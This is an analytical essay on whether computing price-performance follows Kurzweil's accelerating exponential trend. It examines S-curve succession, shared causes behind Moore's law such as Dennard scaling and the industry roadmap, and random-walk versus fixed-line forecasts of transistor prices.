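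The book's figures fit a simple exponential better than a double exponential. The book reports a gain of about 11,200-fold since 2005, with a doubling time of about sixteen months, compared with a year in the 2001 essay. The old formula would have given a gain of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. The book also reports a 2.8 billion-fold gain between 1969 and 2016, or a doubling every 18 months, so any acceleration has been slight. This is good evidence that exponential growth continued, but it weakens the claim that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

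### How S-curves can form a straight line

In *celebrating*, a collection of essays for the fifteenth anniversary of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2020) described how a series of technologies could produce steady growth even if each one eventually reaches a limit. As one technology's S-curve levels off, research money moves to possible successors, one of which is usually already in use in some niche. For example, transistors had a strong market in portable radios by about 1960, when engineers reached the limit of shrinking vacuum tubes.

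An invented example shows how the curves fit together. Suppose that technology A can never exceed 1,000 calculations per second per $1,000, while technology B has a ceiling of 1 million and technology C a ceiling of 1 billion. Each follows the formula

price-performance = ceiling ÷ (1 + 2^(m − t))

where t is the year and m is the year in which the technology reaches half its ceiling. At first each one doubles every year. A reaches half its ceiling in year 10, B in year 30 and C in year 50. The frontier is whichever technology offers the most at the time.

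| Year | A | B | Frontier | Steady growth of 1,000-fold every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.03 | 30 | 6 |
| 10 | 500 | 1 | 500 | 32 |
| 15 | 970 | 31 | 970 | 178 |
| 20 | 999 | 976 | 999 | 1,000 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 30,300 | 30,300 | 5,600 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 31,600 |
| 35 | 1,000 | 970,000 | 970,000 | 178,000 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 999,000 | 1 million |

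The frontier climbs in steps. It touches the steady line in years 0, 20 and 40, and in between it rises to as much as 16 times the line's level. C overtakes B just after year 40, and the pattern repeats. On a logarithmic chart covering fifteen powers of ten, the largest gap between the frontier and the line would take up only 8 percent of the height, and with some scatter the steps would be hard to see.

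The average slope depends on the ceilings and the spacing:

average doubling time = years between technologies × 0.301 ÷ log₁₀(ratio of successive ceilings)

The doubling time here is 20 × 0.301 ÷ 3, or about two years. A technology that raises the ceiling less has to be replaced sooner for the frontier to stay near a straight line. If B's ceiling were only 100 times A's, its successor would have to arrive after about 13 years instead of 20.

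A delay has a lasting effect. If B came ten years late, the frontier would stay near 1,000 until year 30, and by then it would be about 32 times below the steady line. If later technologies then arrived every 20 years, growth would return to its old average rate, but the frontier would remain ten years behind.

S-curves can therefore form a straight line, but they can just as easily form one that bends upward, if the ceilings move further apart, or downward, if the gaps between technologies grow longer. Kurzweil's account of research money gives a reason why a successor might be ready when the old technology slows, but not why its ceiling should be a thousand times higher instead of ten times, because the ceiling's height depends largely on physics.

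Companies also have to fund a successor while it is still worse than the technology they sell. In year 15 of the example, B offers about a thirtieth of what A does. A niche market can support the successor during this period, as portable radios did for the transistor, because their makers cared about size and battery life. Andy Grove of Intel took it as a sign that it was time to switch when a new technology did a job ten times better than the old one. B becomes ten times better than A in year 23, three years after overtaking it.

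A change within the integrated-circuit era shows how one trend can continue through different technologies. Processor clock speeds rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000, then levelled off near 3.5 gigahertz because faster chips produced more heat than cooling systems could affordably remove. Chip makers then put several processors, called cores, on one chip, which let them keep increasing the number of operations a chip could perform per second without raising its clock speed.

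The switch to more cores changed what a buyer got for the money. A program can use extra cores only for work that it can split into parts. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, extra cores can't make the job more than ten times faster. Image processing and web search are easy to split, so makers of chips for those tasks found plenty of buyers. For a task that is harder to split, peak operations per dollar would keep rising smoothly while the user saw little benefit.

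Computing may be unusually suited to such changeovers. A chip consists largely of identical parts, so engineers can fit twice as many on it by halving the area of each, or cutting its length and width by about 30 percent. Twice as many parts can perform roughly twice as many operations. Few other products improve so directly when their parts shrink. But the market has to grow as well, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years. A technically excellent successor could still fail to continue the trend if it sold too little to pay for the factory.

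### The exchange with Allen and Greaves

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published an article in *Technology Review* disputing Kurzweil's forecast of a "singularity" around 2045, when technological change would become too fast for unaided humans to follow. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints long passages from both articles.

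Allen and Greaves regarded Kurzweil's law and others like it as claims that past rates of progress can predict future ones. They wrote that these laws "are not physical laws" and "will work until they don't". They also objected that Kurzweil's forecast assumes a constant supply of more powerful computers.

Most of their case concerned software. They argued that building a mind would require a scientific understanding of human cognition, which a "complexity brake" would delay. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the more researchers learn about the brain, the more they realise there is to know. AI Impacts, in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, found too little support in their article to judge whether progress in brain science and AI was too slow.

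AI developers have since built language models that write essays and pass bar exams without such an understanding. In any case, the brake was an argument about what people could do with computers and had little bearing on how cheap computers would become.

Kurzweil replied that Allen had confused a single technology with the longer trend. Vacuum tubes did eventually stop shrinking, but as that limit approached, researchers put more effort into finding a replacement. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the end of Moore's law as the end of progress in computing. It doesn't answer the wider point, because a series of technologies can also end when no successor arrives. The blogger similarly objected that Kurzweil seemed to infer from past solutions that people would solve every future problem too.

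His other reply was the gas analogy. Each molecule in a gas follows a random walk, so nobody can predict where a particular molecule will be, but the temperature and pressure of the whole gas are highly predictable. In the same way, Kurzweil wrote, "each technology project and contributor is unpredictable", while price-performance follows a predictable path.

### How far computer projects resemble a gas

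A gas follows predictable laws even though the motion of each molecule is unpredictable. Uncertainty about individual projects is therefore not enough by itself to reject the computing trend. The analogy does not show whether computer projects behave like molecules.

A gas has far more molecules than Kurzweil's 2001 chart has machines, so averaging makes the gas much more predictable. When independent variations average out, the remaining uncertainty shrinks with the square root of their number. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so its uncertainty is a few parts in a trillion. The chart has 49 machines spread over a century, or about five per decade. If each one typically missed the trend by a factor of ten, the average for a decade would still be uncertain by a factor of almost three. Counting the millions of people behind the machines instead would help only if their efforts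 were largely independent, and thousands of engineers who rely on the same manufacturing process will share its delays.

Temperature and pressure are averages over many molecules, whereas each point on Kurzweil's 2024 chart shows the best machine of its time. Suppose that 100 teams work independently and that each team's result typically varies by a factor of two. If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their average varies by about 7 percent and the best result by about 35 percent. The best result is therefore much less predictable than the average, but far more predictable than any one team's result.

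Failed projects also affect a record less than they affect an average. If 60 of the 100 teams fail completely, the average collapses, but the best machine may be almost as good as it would have been otherwise. The record also can't fall as long as the best machine stays on sale at the same price. This supports Kurzweil's claim that the failure of individual projects matters little. The claim is weaker when all the teams depend on one technology and that technology reaches its limit.

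Gas molecules also move at the same time, so the differences between faster and slower ones cancel out. Many computer projects run side by side, but the points on the chart come one after another, and engineers usually start from what earlier teams achieved. A delay in one generation can therefore carry over into the next instead of cancelling out. The price curve itself could then follow a random walk, which in Kurzweil's analogy describes the single molecule, whose path nobody can predict.

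The greatest difference between a gas and computing is that computing has no known conserved quantity that fixes its rate of progress. When gas molecules collide in a sealed, insulated container, they exchange energy but the total doesn't change, so the temperature stays constant. If someone pushes more of the gas to one side, collisions soon even it out again.

Kurzweil's theory needs feedback to return price-performance to its earlier trend after a setback, but his first model has no mechanism for this. Suppose a setback leaves both knowledge and computing power at half the level they would otherwise have reached. Under the equation dV/dt = C₁C₂ × V, computing power then grows at the same percentage rate as before, so it stays at half the level of the old trend.

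## The case that the projects shared causes

Kurzweil's equations include no way to recover from setbacks, but an outside influence that acted on many companies at once might provide one. Computer makers competed, but they also hired one another's engineers, relied on the same physics, sold to the same customers and, later, worked to the same timetable. If these links were strong, the projects were not independent of one another.

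Early critics of the integrated circuit wrongly assumed that transistors on the same chip would fail independently. In the early 1960s only 10 to 20 percent of transistors worked. If each transistor on an eight-transistor chip had a separate 20 percent chance of working, all eight would work about once in 390,000 attempts. But many defects are flaws scattered at random across the silicon, and a flaw that ruins one transistor can ruin its neighbour too, as chip-manufacturing specialist Chris Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. A chip with eight transistors therefore worked about as often as a single transistor did.

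Links between companies similarly help them succeed together while shared conditions are good, but make them fail together when those conditions change.

### What later machines inherited

Hard disks store data, so they don't appear on the price-performance curve, but their history shows in detail how one project contributes to another. A disk holds each bit as a tiny magnetised spot. Until 1990, drives read these spots with a coil, but the coil's signal became too weak as the spots shrank. IBM replaced the coil with a magnetoresistive head, which contains a resistor whose resistance changes in a magnetic field.

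IBM took about 20 years to bring the magnetoresistive head to disk drives, according to Bajorek (2014), in *Magnetoresistive (MR) Heads and the Earliest MR Head-Based Disk Drives*. It began the work in 1969, sold a hand-held version for reading price tags in 1975, put another in a tape drive in 1984 and shipped the first disk drive with the new head in 1990. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Chris Bajorek and Dave Thompson* (2017), Christopher Bajorek, who managed much of this work, and his colleague Dave Thompson said that some of the engineers came from an abandoned IBM programme on superconducting circuits and others from one on magnetic bubble memory. About 20 more came from the company's chip factory, because making the heads resembled making chips. A chart of successful machines would include the disk drive but omit the earlier projects that trained some of its engineers.

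The knowledge then spread to competitors. Thompson called IBM "the greatest university for recording people in the world", and rivals hired its former staff. Even so, the rest of the industry took until 1998 to master the new heads. IBM introduced the next type of head in 1997, and its competitors adopted it within two years.

People can also pass on bad habits. Thompson recalled that an early IBM project to coat disks with a thin magnetic film failed badly. Its veterans kept defending the older coating long after they should have dropped it, and IBM's main disk laboratory fell behind.

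Each team inherits the work of earlier teams, so a new machine is usually at least as good as the last, but delays carry over too. If companies became more secretive, or experienced engineers retired without training successors, each team would have to re-solve more problems itself, and price-performance would improve more slowly.

### Why smaller transistors were better

For several decades, shrinking a transistor improved almost everything about it at once. The IBM engineer Robert Dennard worked out the rule, which was to reduce the transistor's dimensions and voltage in the same proportion. The table shows the effect of reducing both by about 30 percent.

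| Property | After one shrink |
|---|---|
| Area of each transistor | Half |
| Switching speed | 1.4 times as fast |
| Power used by each transistor | Half |
| Heat from each square centimetre | Unchanged |
| Operations per second from each square centimetre | 2.8 times as many |

The last figure, which combines twice as many transistors with 1.4 times the speed, equals 1.4 cubed. According to Kevin Kelly's essay *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* (The Technium, around 2009), the physicist and engineer Carver Mead found the same cubic relationship after Moore asked him in 1967 how far miniaturisation could go.

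These gains reached buyers because the price of finished silicon hardly changed. *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore 2006) says it had been roughly a billion dollars an acre, or about $25 per square centimetre, for as long as Moore had been in the business. At a constant price per area, a 2.8-fold gain in operations per area is also a 2.8-fold gain per dollar. Price-performance would then double every two years if a new generation arrived every three years, and about every 1.3 years if one arrived every two. The doubling time of 1.6 years in Nordhaus's data for 1970 to 2002 lies between these figures.

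Keeping the price constant took a lot of work. Mack reports that the share of chips that worked rose from around 20 percent in the 1970s to between 80 and 90 percent, while manufacturers moved to larger discs of silicon. Machines for printing circuits became 100 times as expensive over 35 years, but also 100 times as fast.

Every chip maker depended on the same scaling rule, so its failure affected them all. In the early 2000s, transistors became so small that current leaked through them even when they were off. Engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage, and shrinking a transistor no longer made it both faster and more efficient. This helped end the growth of clock speeds. If each two-year generation brings no gain beyond doubling the number of transistors, price-performance doubles every two years instead of every 16 months.

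Rising silicon costs can weaken the trend further. In the decade before 2015, according to IEEE Spectrum, the area of a transistor shrank by about 25 percent a year while the cost of finished silicon rose by about 10 percent a year. Together these rates make a transistor 17.5 percent cheaper each year and halve its cost every 3.6 years, compared with 2.4 years if the cost of silicon had stayed the same. Transistors would stop getting cheaper if the cost of silicon rose by a third each year.

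### Customers in common

The first integrated circuits cost more than the same circuits built from separate parts. Mack writes that their only real customers were NASA and the US military, which gave several young companies a reason to keep making them. A smaller space or weapons programme could have delayed all those companies at once.

Commercial demand later paid for larger factories. Moore reported that the industry's revenue grew about a hundredfold between Intel's founding in 1968 and 2004. He also noted that revenue had bumps while the number of transistors sold rose smoothly. A bump of the same size looks much smaller on a logarithmic chart of transistor numbers than on one of revenue, because the transistor chart has to cover many more powers of ten. Slumps in demand could therefore have affected transistor sales without being easy to see on the chart.

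Large customers also kept their suppliers at a similar technical level. Companies such as Dell, HP and Apple wanted at least two sources for every disk drive, partly so that they could bargain over the price. Bajorek complained that IBM couldn't sell them a superior drive until a competitor could offer one too. A lone breakthrough therefore earned less than it might have, while a company that fell behind could go out of business. Both pressures would keep products closer to the industry's usual level, but they wouldn't determine how fast that level rose.

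If buyers lose interest in an improvement, progress can slow long before engineers reach a physical limit. Kelly gives the example of digital cameras, whose manufacturers increased pixel counts exponentially for about a decade, until most customers decided they had enough and began to care about speed and performance in low light. Computing has a similar weakness, because the equipment for each new generation costs more. Moore wrote in 2006 that capital costs were already rising faster than revenue.

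### A schedule for the whole industry

To move to smaller transistors, a chip maker needs finer printing machines, new chemicals and new testing equipment, all ready at about the same time and usually from different suppliers. No supplier sold the tools for making magnetoresistive disk heads, so IBM's engineers had to design and build their own. Thompson thought that a disk company that bought its parts would have struggled to change everything at once, and that a failed attempt could have bankrupted it.

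In the 1990s the US Semiconductor Industry Association began publishing a technology roadmap that reduced this problem. The roadmap listed the improvements that future generations of chips would require and when manufacturers would need them. A chemical supplier could then invest in a new product with some confidence that the matching printing machines would exist.

According to Moore, companies did not analyse their pace at first. Later they noticed that a new generation, with twice the density of components, arrived about every three years, and they deliberately tried to keep this up. The roadmap then made the three-year cycle a formal goal. In 1996 Moore called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that a company that left the curve would fall behind.

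Mead went further, saying that the law was about human belief and that "when people believe in something, they'll put energy behind it". He had spent years taking Moore's latest graphs to companies, universities and the military, trying to convince people that transistors could keep shrinking. The Technium quotes a harsher account from Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Bell Laboratories, who described managers telling a thousand researchers to double a processor's performance in 18 months or lose their jobs.

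Moore and Mead helped create the expectation they described, so they knew it well but also had reason to think it important. Awareness of the trend clearly affected what companies did. The best evidence in Moore's account is that some companies, once they recognised the three-year cycle, moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead of competitors. This also took them off the old trend. Density grows 10-fold in a decade on a three-year cycle and 32-fold on a two-year cycle, so a forecaster who had trusted the three-year cycle would have underestimated the density of their chips by a factor of about three after ten years.

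A schedule can't make a difficult technology work. The industry had hoped to start printing chips with extreme ultraviolet light as early as 2004, but it was still waiting in 2015. Meanwhile, manufacturers printed the finest features in two passes, which took twice as long. This kept density rising but raised costs. Companies can therefore meet a target for transistors while computing per dollar falls behind its earlier trend.

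If the industry abandoned its common schedule, investing early would be riskier for suppliers, and new generations would probably arrive later and less regularly. Doubt about the future seems less dangerous, because chip makers carried on despite predictions that Moore's law would end. IBM scientists predicted in 1978 that it had ten years left, and in 1988 they again gave it ten years. Moore expected it to end when features reached 250 nanometres, a size the industry passed in 1997.

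### Whether more effort makes the line steeper

According to Kelly, IBM chose how fast its disks improved. For 35 years it raised their data density by about 25 percent a year, which kept its profits comfortable because it owned the patents. Smaller competitors then began improving faster. In 1990 IBM ordered an improvement of 60 percent a year, which cut the doubling time from about three years to 18 months. Competitors responded, and by the late 1990s density was more than doubling every year.

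The acceleration is well documented. Grochowski and Halem (2003), in *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems*, give growth rates of 25, 60 and then 100 percent a year. ATP, a US government programme that supported industrial research, put growth at under 30 percent a year in 1991. But neither source mentions an order from IBM's management. Grochowski and Halem link the changes to new technologies. The textbook *Disk Drive Science* also credits the new read heads, but it dates the recovery to the mid-1980s, several years before any drive with such a head went on sale.

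Kelly's figure for the early decades also looks too low. Growth of 25 percent a year from 1956 to 1991, 60 percent until 1997 and 100 percent until 2002 would have multiplied density by 1.3 million, but Grochowski and Halem report that it grew by a factor of 35 million. If the later rates and dates are about right, growth must have averaged 37 percent a year before 1991, so the period of 25 percent growth was probably shorter than 35 years.

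IBM had a motive to speed up. Its internal study *Competitive Storage Technology*, from 1989 or 1990, warned that Hitachi had shipped a drive only a year after IBM's, with twice the capacity. Hitachi had since announced another drive that stored 64 million bits per square inch, almost twice the density of the one it had shipped. But IBM had been working on its new heads since 1969, so managers responding to Hitachi in 1990 could at most have put them into products sooner.

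Laboratory records suggest that part of the faster growth in products' storage density came from selling existing discoveries sooner. IBM's researchers in San Jose stored a billion bits on a square inch in 1989 and 11.6 billion in late 1997, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Big, Bad Bit Stuffers of IBM* (1998). That is growth of about 36 percent a year, compared with 60 percent for products. In 1989 the laboratory's density was about 16 times that of Hitachi's newly announced drive. A product line that started at that drive's density and improved by 60 percent a year would have reduced the laboratory's lead to about four times by 1997. Over the same period IBM brought its researchers and product engineers closer together, and the product division came to pay for a third of the laboratory's research. Selling discoveries sooner can't keep adding to growth once products have caught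 up with the laboratory.

This effort also came from outside IBM. An ATP project that ended in 1997 helped American companies remove the main technical barriers to storing 10 billion bits on a square inch. Mark Kryder, chief technical officer of the disk maker Seagate, guessed that the industry could double its growth rate for less than twice the research money.

Chip makers got a much worse return over the long run. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The extra researchers only kept the doubling time roughly constant. This result doesn't fit Kurzweil's second model, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to spending.

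A response in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* called an earlier version of the estimate unsurprising. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first did. Measured by density added, each researcher has become far more productive. This is a reasonable objection to calling ideas "harder to find", but it doesn't matter for extrapolating the trend, because each doubling has still needed more people than the last.

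An 18-fold increase spread evenly over 25 doublings means each doubling took about 12 percent more researchers than the one before. If the number of researchers stopped growing and everything else stayed the same, each doubling would take about 12 percent longer than the last. If the first took two years, ten doublings would take about 35 years instead of 20. This calculation assumes that all the researchers were needed. If competing companies often duplicated one another's work, the slowdown could be milder.

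### Kelly's reply

Kelly accepted that money and expectations can change the slope of the curve, but he didn't think they could explain why the curve exists. Disk density began to grow exponentially in 1956, nine years before Moore's paper. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves for the falling cost of reading and writing DNA, reviewers told him they knew of no evidence for such a trend. Kelly also cited Kurzweil's five technologies, whose curve begins long before anyone could have used it as a target. He concluded that the exponential comes from the technology and that economics determines how steep it is.

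The dates show that exponential growth doesn't require a published curve, but they don't rule out that expectations mattered later. The computing data from before 1940 are also too poor to support much of the argument.

Kelly also compared chips with solar panels. He argued that if belief were enough, investors who wanted cheap solar power could have produced a Moore's law for it, but that the cost of panels had not fallen exponentially. This was his weakest example, because the inflation-adjusted price of solar panels fell from roughly $100 per watt in the mid-1970s to less than 40 cents in 2019, halving about every five years. Much of that fall had already happened when he wrote.

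The later prices also undercut another part of Kelly's theory. He noticed that all his examples of exponential progress involved making things smaller, and he thought this made their progress regular. Manufacturers can't shrink a solar panel the way they shrink a transistor, because it has to be large enough to catch sunlight, yet its cost fell exponentially too. Kelly still has a point about speed. Chips improved more than twice as fast as solar panels, even though both industries work with silicon and wanted rapid progress, so belief alone evidently doesn't determine how fast a technology improves.

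He found further support in the gap between processors, whose power doubled every 21 months, and memory chips, whose density doubled every 16. Both had the same engineers and funding sources, so he attributed the difference to the technologies themselves. IEEE Spectrum's more ordinary explanation is that memory chips are huge arrays of identical transistors and are simpler to design.

Kryder suggested that product cycles were another shared cause. A company takes one or two years to design, test and manufacture a new product, and in that time most engineers can manage a twofold improvement, while a fivefold one is very hard. That would explain why so many technologies on Kelly's list doubled every year or two. But Kelly had looked for exponential examples, and he admitted that most technologies don't improve exponentially. Product cycles alone don't seem to explain the doubling, since makers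 of steel and electric motors have them too.

### Testing a trend by changing history

Even when the causes of a trend are uncertain, one can ask how easily different events might have broken it. In *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models* (2012), the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed imagining plausible changes to the past that would alter the data behind a forecast, and so the forecast, without altering the real outcome, or that would alter the outcome without altering the data. If either kind of change is easy to find, the forecast probably depends on something the model leaves out.

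Armstrong thinks Kurzweil's wider law, which treats the evolution of life, the growth of technology and the growth of computing as a single accelerating process, fails this test. Different climates or asteroid impacts could have changed the speed of evolution, a volcanic eruption could have wiped out early humans, and inventors could have built the first computer much earlier or later. Any of these changes would have disturbed the pattern Kurzweil used to predict the future. Most of them concern events long before computers, so they give little reason to doubt the price-performance curve on its own.

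Moore's law did much better. Armstrong imagined that Intel had gone bankrupt, that silicon was scarce, that nobody had discovered the usual way of printing circuits, or that people had missed some important use for computers. None of these changes clearly stopped the trend. He admitted nobody really knew what caused the trend, but thought it was a sign of strength that it was so hard to break.

One commenter argued that Armstrong had treated Moore's law too leniently, since an asteroid in 1985 or a worldwide conversion to the Amish way of life would have ended it. Armstrong answered that such a disaster would ruin almost any forecast. He had used disasters as objections to Kurzweil's law because that law is supposed to hold through a history full of them. He said the fair test for Moore's law was economic or political trouble, and that real recessions had done it little harm. He conceded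 that a global communist takeover might have stopped it.

Another commenter asked how anyone could judge whether an imagined history was plausible. While testing a different model, Armstrong had suggested that ancient Greece might have had an industrial revolution. A reader replied that engineers couldn't build useful steam engines without cheap iron strong enough to hold the pressure. Armstrong defended such arguments as an improvement because they make people discuss causes instead of whether a curve looks convincing.

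The same problem affects his verdict on Moore's law. A person who doesn't know what sustains a trend will struggle to imagine its failure, so a trend can pass the test because the person applying it knows too little. Knowing the physics makes a damaging change easy to find. If current had begun to leak through transistors when they were ten times as wide, the problem would have arrived 13 to 20 years earlier, because reaching a tenth of the width takes between six and seven generations. Chip makers might have kept adding transistors, but computing per dollar would have grown more slowly from then on. Commenters also disagreed about physical limits. One thought they must eventually slow progress, while another replied that engineers had broken many supposed limits before.

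Some readers thought the roadmap explained why Moore's law was so accurate. One compared the roadmap to a goal-tracking app, whose user works harder after falling below the target line and relaxes after rising above it. Kurzweil's equations don't include this kind of correction. Another reader asked why, in that case, the industry didn't aim to double every month. The likely answer is that companies can only correct delays small enough for their engineers and budgets to handle.

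The history of chips gives limited support to the comparison. Companies didn't relax when they realised they could beat the three-year cycle, so any correction worked better after delays than after successes. An earlier setback had a lasting effect. In 1975 Moore expected a new type of memory chip to keep the number of components doubling every year until about 1980. But radiation from the chips' own packaging turned out to make them lose data, and Intel gave up on them. Growth immediately slowed to a doubling every two years, so after five years chips had less than a fifth of the components that yearly doubling would have given them.

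## What independence between projects would imply

Shared suppliers, customers and schedules tied computer projects together, but each project had some luck of its own, such as a design that worked unexpectedly well or a factory that opened late. Suppose this luck was completely independent across projects. If it determined a machine's whole performance, a steady exponential trend would be almost impossible. If it determined only the machine's distance from a fixed line, forecasts from the line would be very reliable. If it determined how much each team improved on the best existing machine, exponential growth would continue on average, but forecasts would become much less certain further into the future.

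### A fresh draw for every machine

If each team drew its machine's price-performance at random from the same range, regardless of what earlier teams had achieved, each of the first n machines would be equally likely to be the best. The nth machine would therefore have a 1 in n chance of setting a record. That chance would be 1 in 2 for the second machine, 1 in 10 for the tenth and 1 in 49 for the 49th.

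Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

*Extremes and Records* (2019) points out that this sum grows very slowly. For the 49 machines on Kurzweil's 2001 chart, it comes to about 4.5 records, counting the first machine as one. Another 49 machines would add only 0.7 to the sum, and there would be an even chance that none of them beat the existing best.

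Under this model, every ordering of the machines is equally likely. The chance that each of the 24 latest machines would beat all 25 of the earliest is about 1 in 63 trillion. Even a less complete separation between old and new machines would make a fixed range implausible.

Records become much more common if the range itself rises. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, reviews the mathematics of a range that moves up by the same amount at each step. The chance of a record then stops shrinking and settles at a constant level. Kurzweil's fitted formula rises by about one doubling per machine. If the machines typically missed it by a factor of ten, about 17 of the 49 would set records. (This figure assumes that the misses follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which an exact formula exists.)

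A sceptic could defend the fixed range by pointing out that the number of computer projects has grown. Wergen describes a 1975 model of sports records in which an exponentially growing population of athletes breaks records at a steady rate, although no generation is more talented than the last. The best result can even grow exponentially if exceptional results are common enough. Suppose half of all machines are at least twice as good as the worst possible machine, a tenth are at least ten times as good, and so on. Ten times as many attempts would then make the best machine roughly ten times better.

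But there were far too few projects for this to explain the trend in computing. The 63 billion-fold gain between the 1905 Burroughs and the 2002 Dell would have taken roughly 63 billion attempts. Ordinary machines also wouldn't have improved, since each new one would come from the same range as before. The Dell was a mass-produced desktop, yet it offered about 290 million times as much computing per dollar as the IBM 704, so projects can't have been independent in this sense.

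### Scatter around a fixed line

In a trend-stationary model, each machine's result scatters independently around a line that doesn't move. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write it as

y_t = y_0 + μt + e_t

Here y_t is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year t, and y_0 is where the line starts. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in the logarithm, which is negative if the cost is falling. The last term, e_t, is that year's independent error.

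If projects are independent, their results vary around the trend line like the weights of flour bags filled by a shopkeeper's machine whose setting is changed by the same percentage every year. Each result helps the forecaster estimate the line, but a bad year doesn't affect later prices. If a transistor costs 50 percent more than the line implies this year, the forecaster still expects next year's price to be on the line.

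If the forecaster knows the trend line exactly, the range of likely errors is as narrow for 50 years ahead as for one. A teaching note, *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models*, derives this result and adds that most economists find such ranges too optimistic.

In practice the forecaster has to estimate the line, and small errors in its slope matter more further ahead. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, give an approximate formula for the variance of the forecast error:

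variance = σ² × (1 + 4/T + 12h/T² + 12h²/T³)

T is the number of past observations, h is the number of years ahead, and σ is the standard deviation of the scatter around the line. With several decades of data, the terms after the 1 stay small for a long time.

The reliability of these forecasts depends on something outside the projects that keeps bringing them back to the same trend line, as an industry schedule might do after small delays.

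### Independent improvements to the frontier

Now suppose each team starts from the frontier, the best price-performance anyone has achieved, and tries to improve it. A coin toss decides whether the project succeeds. If it fails, the frontier stays where it was.

The result depends on whether a successful project multiplies the frontier or adds a fixed amount to it. The table shows the level a frontier reaches after ten projects if it starts at 1,000 calculations per second per $1,000.

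| Successes in ten projects | Each success multiplies the frontier by 4 | Each success adds 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16,000 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 1 million | 11,000 |
| 8 | 66 million | 17,000 |

Five successes is the typical result, and the chance of getting between two and eight is 98 percent. In the middle column, the frontier typically doubles with each project, which is exponential growth. In the last column, it rises by an average of 1,000 per project, which is linear. After 20 projects, the typical frontier would be about a billion with multiplication and 21,000 with addition.

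Price-performance can grow exponentially even if each project succeeds or fails independently, provided that each improvement is proportional to what already exists. Shrinking transistors worked this way for several decades, because the same percentage reduction in size gave the same percentage gain whatever the starting size. If each new design had instead added a fixed number of operations per second, the same successes would have produced linear growth.

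Multiplying by a series of factors is the same as adding their logarithms. This gives the random walk with drift, in which each year's value equals the previous one plus an average step and a random shock:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Over t years, this becomes

y_t = y_0 + μt + n_1 + n_2 + … + n_t

This formula contains every shock since the start, whereas the formula for the fixed line contains only the current year's error. In the example of the transistor that is 50 percent too expensive, the forecaster now expects the price to stay 50 percent above its old path, with price-performance growing at its usual average rate from there. The history of Intel's failed memory chip fits this pattern better than a return to a fixed line, because the industry did not later make up the lost doublings.

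In the random walk model, each project's luck is independent, but each point on the chart still depends on the last because the new team starts from the old team's machine. Independence between projects therefore doesn't establish the third step of the objection to the trend, that nothing links one point to the next. The objection needs a further reason to think that the average improvement will shrink.

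### A ten-year forecast for transistors

Transistor prices show how much the choice between the two models matters. Farmer and Lafond had 38 years of prices, which gave them 37 yearly changes. The drift was −0.50, so the price typically fell by 39 percent a year and halved every 1.4 years. The volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly changes, was 0.24, so a typical year differed from the average by a factor of about 1.27. These prices leave out gains in speed, so they cover only part of the improvement in computing.

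At the average rate, the natural logarithm of a transistor's cost falls by 5.0 in ten years. Since e⁵ is about 148, the median forecast is that a transistor will cost 1/148 as much after a decade.

For a random walk with drift, the variance of the forecast error is

variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the volatility, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes. The first term in brackets represents future shocks, which accumulate. The second is there because the forecaster has only estimated the drift, and any mistake in it counts again every year. For transistors, the calculation goes as follows:

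1. With τ = 10 and m = 37, the brackets give 10 + 100/37 = 12.70.
2. Multiplying by 0.24², or 0.0576, gives a variance of 0.732.
3. The standard deviation is the square root, 0.855.
4. A 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, or 1.68.
5. The logarithm therefore falls by between 3.32 and 6.68, so the price falls by a factor of between about 28 and 790.

The volatility is also an estimate, and allowing for this widens the range slightly, to between 26 and 840.

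For the fixed line, the forecaster must first calculate the scatter from the volatility. The change between two years contains both years' errors, so its variance is twice that of the scatter, as Clements and Hendry show. The variance of the scatter is therefore half of 0.0576, or 0.0288. With 38 observations and a ten-year horizon, their formula multiplies this by 1.21, giving a variance of 0.0349 and a standard deviation of 0.187. If the latest price lies on the line, the central forecast is still 148, but the 95 percent range is only about 100 to 210.

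| Years ahead | Median fall in price | 95% range, random walk | 95% range, fixed line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.0 to 2.7 | 1.2 to 2.3 |
| 10 | 148-fold | 28 to 790 | 100 to 210 |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 1,600 to 300,000 | 15,000 to 32,000 |

The choice of model makes little difference to the forecast of next year's price. For a forecast 20 years out, the top of the random walk's range is almost 200 times the bottom, compared with about two times for the fixed line.

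The wide range seems less alarming when converted to years of progress. At the average rate, a 28-fold fall takes 6.7 years and a 790-fold fall takes 13.3. A forecaster who expects ten years of progress should therefore allow for about seven to 13. An error of that size would matter a great deal to someone pricing a product, but much less to someone estimating the decade when a certain amount of computing will become affordable.

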